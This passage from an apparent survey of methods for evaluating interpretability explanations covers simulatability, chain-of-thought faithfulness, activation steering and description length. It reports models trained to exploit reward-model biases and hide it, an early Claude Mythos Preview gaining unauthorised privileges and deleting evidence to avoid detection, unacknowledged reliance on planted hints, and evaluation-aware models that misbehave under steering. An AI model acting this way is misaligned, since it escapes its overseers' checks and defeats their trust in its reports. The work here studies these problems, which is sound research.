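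Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested automated auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that a team had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Auditors using natural language autoencoders could find the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned the same made-up research about biases. When a description mentioned that research, the idea may have come from the verbalizer's training and not from the activation. The auditors' conclusion was correct either way, but their success is weaker evidence that the descriptions were true of the activations.

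Bazzani and Mossing built tests with clearer answers. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, it answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The verbalizer received only the activations, so they must have contained the relevant clues. The verbalizer may still have made the final inference itself, as Chalnev warned.

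Another of their tests comes closer to what Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it concerns the cause of an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from a description alone whether the mark had influenced Qwen. Scores rose during the first 100 steps of training but not afterwards, and none of the improvements to the method helped much. On two other tests, about historical periods and methods of solving mathematical problems, scores fell with further training even though reconstruction kept improving.

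The claims that matter most in an audit are the hardest to confirm by other means. Bazzani and Mossing describe an investigation of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had devised a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to descriptions of its activations, the model did this clean-up to avoid detection. The transcript shows that the model deleted the evidence, but it cannot show why. Šekrst and Geld would report such a claim separately from the parts of a description that only identify the state, and mark it as a hypothesis until someone tests it. They suggest rewriting the claim and reconstructing the activation from both versions of the description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions,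 as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

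## How well an explanation predicts behaviour

A claim about why a model did something usually implies what it will do in other situations, and anyone can check that without examining the model's activations. Researchers measure how useful an explanation is for prediction through simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the model's answer to one question and the explanation for it, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question.

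Suppose an observer predicts 60 of a model's 100 answers correctly without an explanation and 75 with it. The gain is 15 answers out of a possible 40, so the explanation closes 37.5% of the gap:

(75 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.375

A score of 1 would mean that the explanation made prediction perfect, and a negative score would mean that it misled the observer.

### What the score depends on

The same explanation can get different scores from different observers. If an observer who knows the subject better correctly predicts 80 of 100 answers without the explanation and 85 with it, the explanation closes only 25% of the gap to perfect prediction.

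The choice of new questions also affects the test. If they are very close to the original, the model will nearly always repeat its answer, so the observer can predict it without the explanation. If they are too different, the explanation doesn't give the observer enough information. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would also need to know what it thinks a dollar bill weighs. The paper therefore scores explanations on generality, which is whether an observer can apply them to other questions at all, and precision, which is how often the resulting predictions are right.

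The third influence is the baseline, which is what the observer can work out without the explanation. Language models now often replace human observers because user studies are expensive, and they can predict many outputs from general knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The researchers chose test texts on which the classifier was right half the time, so an observer who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Observers that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

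Explanations changed observers' predictions of a model's behaviour only slightly. For a classifier that labelled biographies by profession, one explanation listed academic terms as evidence against "dentist", while another listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Observers scored 71.2% on average with either explanation.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut, but it lets an explanation help observers just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that did only this. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) had already warned that observers may predict correctly because they can guess from the input or because the explanation gives away the answer.

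### Eighteen models explain themselves

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to self-explanations, models' own accounts of why they gave an answer. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. The models chose between two possible answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable accident.

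For most questions, the team looked in the same dataset for a second case that differed in at most two features, such as a patient of a different age. This avoided the implausible cases that editing questions can create. Five language models then acted as observers on 7,000 such pairs. Each observer saw both questions and the model's answer to the first, and predicted the model's answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without.

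Explanations made predictions more accurate on average for all 18 models. They closed between 11.0% (Qwen 3 0.6B) and 36.5% (Gemma 3 4B) of the gap between accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Perfect accuracy was out of reach because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations closed 35.6% of the gap, while always predicting its most likely answer would have closed 77.8%.

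Some failures don't show up in the averages. Explanations closed 42.8% of the gap on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it contradicted that explanation by swerving into the men.

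Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's answer wrongly after reading it. About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require that the observers would have predicted correctly without the explanation, so the count may include answers that were hard to predict anyway.

The gain also varied with the observer. Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with the explanations, and Gemini 3 Flash, which the team tested on fewer pairs, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini 3 Flash was better without explanations than Qwen 3 32B was with them. Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. On pairs where the answer stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations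 and 18% of the time with them. Reminding the observers that answers seldom change might have prevented some of these errors without explanations.

The ranking of the models changed with the baseline. Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations helped least when observers had already seen its first answer. When the team instead measured the benefit of seeing both the answer and the explanation, Qwen 3 0.6B showed the largest benefit of the six models in its family. It almost always chose the same answer, so seeing one answer was very informative.

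### Is predictive gain the same as faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues present their score as a measure of faithfulness. They think reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. By contrast, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness and describes faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process.

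The first approach is practical because anyone can check a prediction, even though nobody can look up the true reasons for a frontier model's answer. Explanations also score higher the more they reveal, so the score should remain informative when models make fewer obvious mistakes. But it does not distinguish predicting a model's outputs from describing how the model produces them. A description of the adder correctly predicted every output of the lookup table, even though the table works differently.

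Mayne and colleagues address part of this worry with a control. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This table shows how much of the gap each kind of explanation closed, averaged over three models per family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
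| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations consistently improved predictions of its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from models with no access to the one being predicted still provided 88–95% of the predictive gain. Some of these explanations may have been true of the predicted model, since different models may weigh a patient's age in the same way. Still, most of the predictive gain is not evidence that a model is reporting on its own computation.

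Mayne and colleagues also conclude that self-explanations contain information that an outsider could not get from the model's inputs and outputs. Their control doesn't establish this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model's behaviour. An outsider who had read several hundred of the model's earlier answers might have written a better explanation than the model or the other models did.

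### Explanations that leave out the cause

Other studies introduce something that influences a model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Many of them test chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues ordered the answer options in a way that biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards a particular choice. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often picked that option but never mentioned the ordering, and they wrote detailed justifications even when the answer was wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that newer models, trained to reason at length, acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

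Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are losing their value because better models no longer fall for the cues, but results from October 2026 suggest otherwise. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, hid a wrong answer in the text surrounding difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. All 11 models chose the planted answer more often than they did without the hint. The rate at which they chose it without acknowledging the hint exceeded the no-hint rate by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5.

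When models had to calculate the planted answer from a rule, most followed the hint without mentioning it at about the rate expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hint often, but almost always said so. One explanation is that a model has to write out a calculation that it can't do internally. Having to reason about the hint may also have made the models less likely to follow it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

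Whether the reasoning mentions a cause also depends on how the information reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics in a question about resettling refugees. They checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. Every model mentioned this more often when the clue was in the user's message than when a tool returned the same text. Models also mentioned it more often when a summary stated the preference than when they had to infer it from raw material such as emails.

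When the clue came from a tool, the share of answers that matched the user's preference with no record of tailoring was 3 to 21 points higher. Some of those answers may have matched by coincidence, since the study used clues for both sides of each issue. The team reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position when given no clue.

An explanation can omit a cause and still score well on the predictive test if the new questions never vary that cause. The heart disease questions varied age and symptoms but contained no planted opinions. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how large an effect such an omitted cause could have. Adding a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. When asked afterwards why, three of the four models tested attributed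 the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. An observer who trusted these explanations would expect the same answer without the sentence, and would usually be wrong. A counterfactual test that included questions both with and without the sentence would therefore detect the omission.

It would not reveal what happened inside the model. The computation that writes the explanation may never use the information about the expert, or may use it without mentioning it. To decide between these, Eftekharizadeh proposes comparing any evidence that the explanation uses a particular variable with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about that variable, and counting only the excess over the control.

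In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that identified the expert's choice almost perfectly. Changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random direction with similar geometry did. That would normally count as good evidence, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", because the cue could reach the explanation by a route the experiment didn't test. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the changes to its activations differed in size from those in the control, so that result is uncertain too.

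The same reasoning applies to predictive scores. For the claim that models report on their own computation, the relevant result from Mayne and colleagues is the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over borrowed explanations, not the full gain of around 30%.

### A false theory and an unusable truth

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a clear example of a false theory that predicts well. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could solve the task by checking either that the brackets nest properly or that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training data contained strings such as "(())", which satisfy both rules, and "(()", which satisfy neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

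Suppose a model checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but someone explains that it checks whether the brackets nest. That explanation predicts the model's answers to familiar strings almost perfectly. But on "))((", which has equal numbers of each but doesn't nest, the explanation predicts "false" and the model answers "true". Some of the simplest models apparently looked only at the first bracket on unfamiliar strings. They couldn't have been using that rule on familiar strings, so their answers to those strings wouldn't have revealed it.

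The score therefore accurately measures an explanation's usefulness within the tested range, but it is misleading as evidence about the mechanism or about other kinds of input.

An explanation can be true but too long to use. If it lists 100 steps and an observer has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each, the observer will complete them all correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). That observer would predict better with a crude rule that is right 80% of the time, whereas a computer that could carry out the steps reliably would do much better with the full explanation. An explanation's usefulness for prediction therefore depends partly on who uses it, while its match to the computation does not.

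Mayne and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with the Qwen 3 models, whose chains of thought averaged 722 words and whose explanations for users averaged 135. The short explanations helped observers more. But length may not be the reason, because the prompt for the short explanations asked the model to name the important features.

### When internals predict better than past behaviour

Anyone with a record of a model's past answers can try to predict its new ones without examining its internals. For prediction, examining the internals is worthwhile only if it improves on this, which is most likely when the past answers fit several rules that lead to different answers on new inputs.

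Li and colleagues searched the bracket models for attention heads that distinguished the places in a string where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models that showed such a head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. The team found a similar pattern in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions.

The heads didn't always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the team made all attention uniform, models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, but models with another type became better. Heads of the second type predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. Someone who finds such a head can infer that the model will probably follow the nesting rule, but would be wrong to say that the head implements it. To discover the correlation,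 the team needed many trained models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they could check, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a frontier model to compare.

With a single model, a researcher can instead test whether a known mechanism is still working. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions correctly. For each task, they first located a variable that the model used on questions it got right. Given a new question, they copied that variable's activations into several of the earlier questions and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If so, the model had probably computed the variable properly. They compared this test with a linear probe and with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its own output. The table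 shows AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Test of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is within a range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| The same, with a different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
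| The same, with distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The test of the mechanism did best in eight of ten settings where the inputs had changed. Confidence did about as well as that test on the original exam questions, probably because the questions covered so many subjects that the researchers knew little about any shared mechanism.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found a narrower advantage when adapting these methods to predict whether a model's verdict on a program would be right. When the programming language changed, a probe trained on the part of Qwen3-Coder-30B's activations that controlled the verdict had an AUC 0.09 higher than that of the model's confidence and 0.04 higher than that of the best method that ignored causal roles. The advantage did not appear consistently for gpt-oss-20b, or when the type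 of programming problem changed.

Some reported advantages come from comparisons with weak baselines. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), probes on activations predicted scores for 41 behaviours with an average correlation of 0.45, against 0.14 for 12 surface features of the text. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) shows that a probe can forecast a reasoning model's behaviour later in its response, but compares the probe only with random guesses and the dataset average. Beating these baselines doesn't show that the probe would beat a good forecast from past behaviour.

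*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used stronger baselines. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems that contained an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Changing that detail sometimes made the model much less confident in the right answer, and the team tried to predict which problems would have this effect. A probe on the activations reached an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the problem's text and 0.480 for a language model acting as judge. But a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, too close to the probe's score for the experiment to show which was better. Anyone who already records a model's output probabilities might therefore gain little from this probe.

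## Control over behaviour and what it shows

Some people want an explanation so that they know what to change. Someone who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests, for example, might look for a refusal direction and add it to the activations. How much control this gives depends on how far the intended behaviour changes, whether it changes only where it should (specificity), and what else changes (side effects). Suppose adding the direction raises refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 95%. If refusals of harmless requests also rise from 2% to 30%, the intervention is not very specific. A fall in the model's maths test score from 80% to 70% would be a side effect.

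Steering often has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* studied 67 behaviours in three open models. Each behaviour that could be reliably changed was steered, and another language model scored the responses for all 67 on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which steering made responses generally more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

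### What successful steering proves

If steering with a vector made from honest and dishonest prompts makes a model more honest, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the model has a concept of honesty and that the vector represents it. Unlike a probe's accuracy, successful steering shows that the vector affected something that matters for the output. Random directions rarely produce the behaviour a researcher wanted, so success is unlikely to be luck.

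Joshi and colleagues accept that steering demonstrates control, which is an intervention result on the causal ladder, but they deny that it shows the model itself uses the named concept. One reason is that the vector may mix several concepts. If the honest prompts also contained more hedging, the vector includes a hedging component, and that component might cause the entire effect.

The vector may also not be unique. Suppose a model's honesty depends on the sum of two activations, a₁ + a₂. Adding 2 to a₁, adding 2 to a₂ or adding 1 to each then has the same effect, so success with one of these vectors doesn't show that it is *the* honesty direction. The vector may also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

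### Dormant pathways and edited facts

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda examined this last possibility in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and showed that a patching experiment can give exactly the predicted answer by activating a dormant pathway.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. For an input x, units 1 and 3 take the value x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is:

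y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network returns x, and only unit 3 carries it to the output. Unit 1 also contains x, but nothing downstream uses it. Unit 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it never does.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines units 1 and 2. The activations are (3, 0, 3) for the input 3 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5. If the researcher runs the network on 3 but sets the strength of this direction to its value for 5, the activations become (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The output changes because the patch pushes unit 2 to a value it never normally takes, by an amount that unit 1 determines, and not because the direction normally carries the input to the output. Patching the units one at a time reveals this, because only patching unit 3 changes the output.

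Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in language models too. Defenders of the method, including Atticus Geiger, replied that the proposed criterion for an illusion would also reject some explanations that seem correct.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps people change it. To locate a fact with causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", restore the activations at one layer, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer returns. Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results for a fact and the success of edits at each layer. Edits could work well in layers where restoring the activations had little effect, so the layer where restoring helps most is not necessarily the best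 place to edit the fact.

Makelov and colleagues suggested dormant pathways as an explanation, since an edit may send the new fact along a route that the model did not use for the old one. If so, tracing could correctly describe the normal computation and still be a poor guide to editing. A successful edit would also be weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in that layer.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

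The main example of steering in safety testing is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios with a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence against itself. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might behave worse in situations that look real.

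To investigate, the researchers subtracted 14 directions from the model's activations, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, one of which contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in 8–9% of scenarios at most and usually in 0–5%. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. The effect varied between sets of tests:

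| Test | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned after subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The steering experiment shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% depended partly on something these directions affect. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* overstates the result by saying that the steering revealed the model was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%. That figure is the highest of 14 results on one set of tests, and choosing the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. It also describes the steered model, and nobody knows how often the unsteered model would misbehave in real situations.

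Attributing the effect to evaluation awareness requires ruling out several side effects. Any strong disturbance might have made the model misbehave, so the researchers excluded garbled responses and, for comparison, subtracted ten random features of the same size. Subtracting the random features reduced mentions of tests less than the original intervention did and never led to misbehaviour, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

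The directions may also have contained something about ethics as well as testing, so that subtracting them directly weakened the model's ethical restraint. This possibility is harder to exclude. Anthropic could not rule it out but considered it less likely, since the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour. Google DeepMind also doubts it but calls it an important confounder to check. The financial crimes result is some evidence against it, because a direct push towards misconduct might have shown up there too, while removing test awareness should matter little where such awareness is already rare. But the model may have been further from misbehaving in those scenarios.

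Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning without garbling its text. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual when unsteered models misbehave. In another, it noted that using data marked "DO NOT USE" violated the policy and then used the data anyway, so in that case it had not overlooked the problem.

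The researchers then looked for signs that the directions matter without steering. For each of the 100 scenarios, they sampled ten responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. One of these, "fake or suspicious content", had also become more active on such scenarios during training. The features therefore seem to contribute to normal behaviour, though they explain little of its variation.

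It is also unclear whether "evaluation awareness" is one concept. Directions for fiction, dreams and machine-generated text all reduced mentions of tests, but they affected misbehaviour differently. The model may separately represent that a text is fictional, that its contents are suspicious and that someone is testing it. The link between evaluation awareness and behaviour may also differ between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness has so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

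### Good detectors that steer badly

If finding a concept were the same as finding out how to control it, the best detectors would also be the best steering vectors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured the two separately for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that did not. For steering, it had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was:

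overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The main results were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
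| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Learned feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Learned feature chosen for its detection accuracy | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best detectors but were worse at steering than almost every other method. Choosing a learned feature for its accuracy greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Prompting, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, gave the most control.

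One reason a probe that detects a concept well may steer poorly is that it may work by cancelling noise. Suppose one activation is a₁ = concept + noise and another, a₂, contains only the same noise. A probe can recover the concept perfectly by calculating a₁ − a₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only a₁. Steering along the probe's direction would also lower a₂, which could have unrelated effects. The difference between average activations with and without the concept gives (1, 0), the direction in which the concept actually changes them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that how widely a vector separates examples with and without a behaviour does not correlate with how well it steers.

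The scores for learned features were low partly because many of their automatic labels were poor, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features with tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. But *AxBench* used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new concepts may have been easier. The study shows that better labels help, but it doesn't show that learned features match LoRA on the same task.

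Newer steering methods have also overtaken prompting on the *AxBench* score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models using 15 measures. A-PSR, one of the newer methods, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the concept score on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2.

The comparison between steering and prompting changed when the team also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method had a stronger intended effect than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. This overall result gives 11 measures equal weight, and some steering methods did better than prompting on particular measures. Steering also has the practical advantage that people can adjust its strength continuously.

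### Interference between features

Some side effects may arise because directions overlap. Suppose a model represents honesty by the direction (1, 0) and politeness by (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of the honesty direction then raises the politeness reading by 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the overlap were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the reading would rise by only 0.5. A large dictionary can't avoid overlaps entirely, but training can reduce them.

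Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out how much this could help. They assumed that activations are exact sums of features and proved an upper limit on the average squared gap between an intervention's ideal and actual effects on the output. The part of the limit that comes from changing feature j is proportional to:

δ² · Σₖ≠ⱼ (fⱼ · fₖ)²

Here δ is the size of the change and fⱼ · fₖ is the overlap between two features. Halving every overlap therefore reduces this part of the limit to a quarter of its size.

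To test the idea, they trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlaps and inserted it into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model around it. In 30 maths word problems, they swapped features for 12 men's names, and each swap should have changed only the name in the solution. Across 3,960 tests, the new name appeared 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums in a separate trial, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

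This was a fairly easy test of isolation because the name does not affect the answer. A broader measure, the share of the original text preserved after the swap, rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%, and weaker penalties lowered it. Because the team also changed the model to suit the new features, the experiment suggests a way to build models that are easier to control but does not show which concepts the original model used.

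Reducing overlaps would probably leave many side effects in place. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the similarity of two behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, and a symmetric measure like similarity can't capture that. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had opposite effects like these. Later layers process the change that steering makes, so its consequences depend on more than the angle between two vectors.

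### From a control handle to evidence for a concept

Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". Before concluding that it also corresponds to a concept the model uses, they would want evidence that it transfers to new data, acts specifically, and combines properly with other parts of the computation.

Testing whether a steering method transfers requires measuring its side effects as well as its intended effect. Yang and colleagues tried English steering methods on prompts in four other languages. In the smaller model, steering with a simple difference between averages raised the concept score by 0.31 points, the same as in English, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages.

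To test specificity, researchers need to say in advance what should change and what should not. If a direction represents Texas, replacing it with California should change the model's answers about the state's capital, governor and largest city, but not its arithmetic. A random direction can be too weak a comparison, as Eftekharizadeh's experiment showed. A direction for a related concept, made by the same procedure, is better. For evaluation awareness, this might be a direction for caution or moral concern. If subtracting that direction produced the same pattern of misbehaviour, researchers could conclude little about awareness of tests from the original result.

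Combining interventions can rule out explanations that single interventions cannot. In the Dallas example, replacing "Texas" with "California" gave "Sacramento". Replacing "capital" with "largest city" should give "Houston". If the two directions represent separate steps, making both changes should give "Los Angeles", an answer that neither change produces alone and that adding up their effects on the output would not predict.

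Joshi and colleagues note that edits to a model's stored facts do not combine in this way, but some weight changes from fine-tuning do add up. They consider it an open question when steering vectors combine.

For evaluation awareness, researchers could subtract the direction and also make the scenarios more realistic. If subtracting the direction works by removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested, it should have little effect once realistic scenarios have already removed that suspicion. If it increases misbehaviour just as much in these scenarios, it is probably working in some other way.

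## How well a set of concepts organises behaviour

Explanations can individually pass tests of faithfulness, prediction and control and still be a collection of unconnected claims. Organisation is a standard for the whole set of concepts, which should cover a lot of behaviour briefly and at a suitable level of detail. A researcher with only the concepts "helpful" and "unhelpful" could classify every response but predict little about any of them. Using a separate concept for every response would keep all the detail without summarising anything.

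### Measuring brevity in bits

One way to compare vocabularies is by description length. Suppose a researcher wants to send a colleague an exact record of what a model did. In a two-part code, the researcher first sends definitions of the concepts and then uses them to describe each behaviour:

total length = length of the concepts + length of the behaviour given the concepts

Both lengths are in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A behaviour to which the concepts give probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a likely behaviour gets a short code. A probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and 1/16 takes 4. The second part of the code therefore measures how much the concepts leave unpredicted, while the first part measures how long the concepts themselves take to describe. The first part counts against long lists, such as the list of images that fitted the V-shape neuron's activity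 perfectly.

In a hypothetical example, vocabulary A takes 2,000 bits to define and then 4 bits to describe each behaviour. Vocabulary B has fewer or cruder concepts, so it takes 500 bits to define and then 5 bits per behaviour. Without a vocabulary, each behaviour takes 8 bits to describe.

| Behaviours to describe | No vocabulary | Vocabulary A | Vocabulary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **800** | 2,400 | 1,000 |
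| 1,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | **5,500** |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | **42,000** | 50,500 |

Concept sets A and B organise 1,500 behaviours equally well, and A is better for larger numbers. So the best concepts depend on the range of behaviour a researcher wants to cover. Someone who studies one narrow task may be right to use cruder concepts than a colleague who audits the whole model.

Description length also gives little weight to rare behaviour. Suppose one of the 10,000 behaviours is an act of sabotage, and B has no concept for it, so describing the act takes 40 bits instead of 5. If adding the concept would take 100 bits, the shortest code omits it, because the concept would save only 35 bits per act and so shorten the total only if there were at least three such acts. Someone looking for sabotage therefore has to give errors about it more weight than its frequency would justify.

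### The explanatory virtues

Brevity is only one of the qualities that scientists value in a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, combine several of them in an explanatory virtues framework. Part of their motivation was a case in which two teams had published mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model doing the same task. They call a quality a virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true, and they take their virtues from four accounts in the philosophy of science:

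- The Bayesian account favours explanations that make the observed data probable and connect separate observations.
- Thomas Kuhn's account adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
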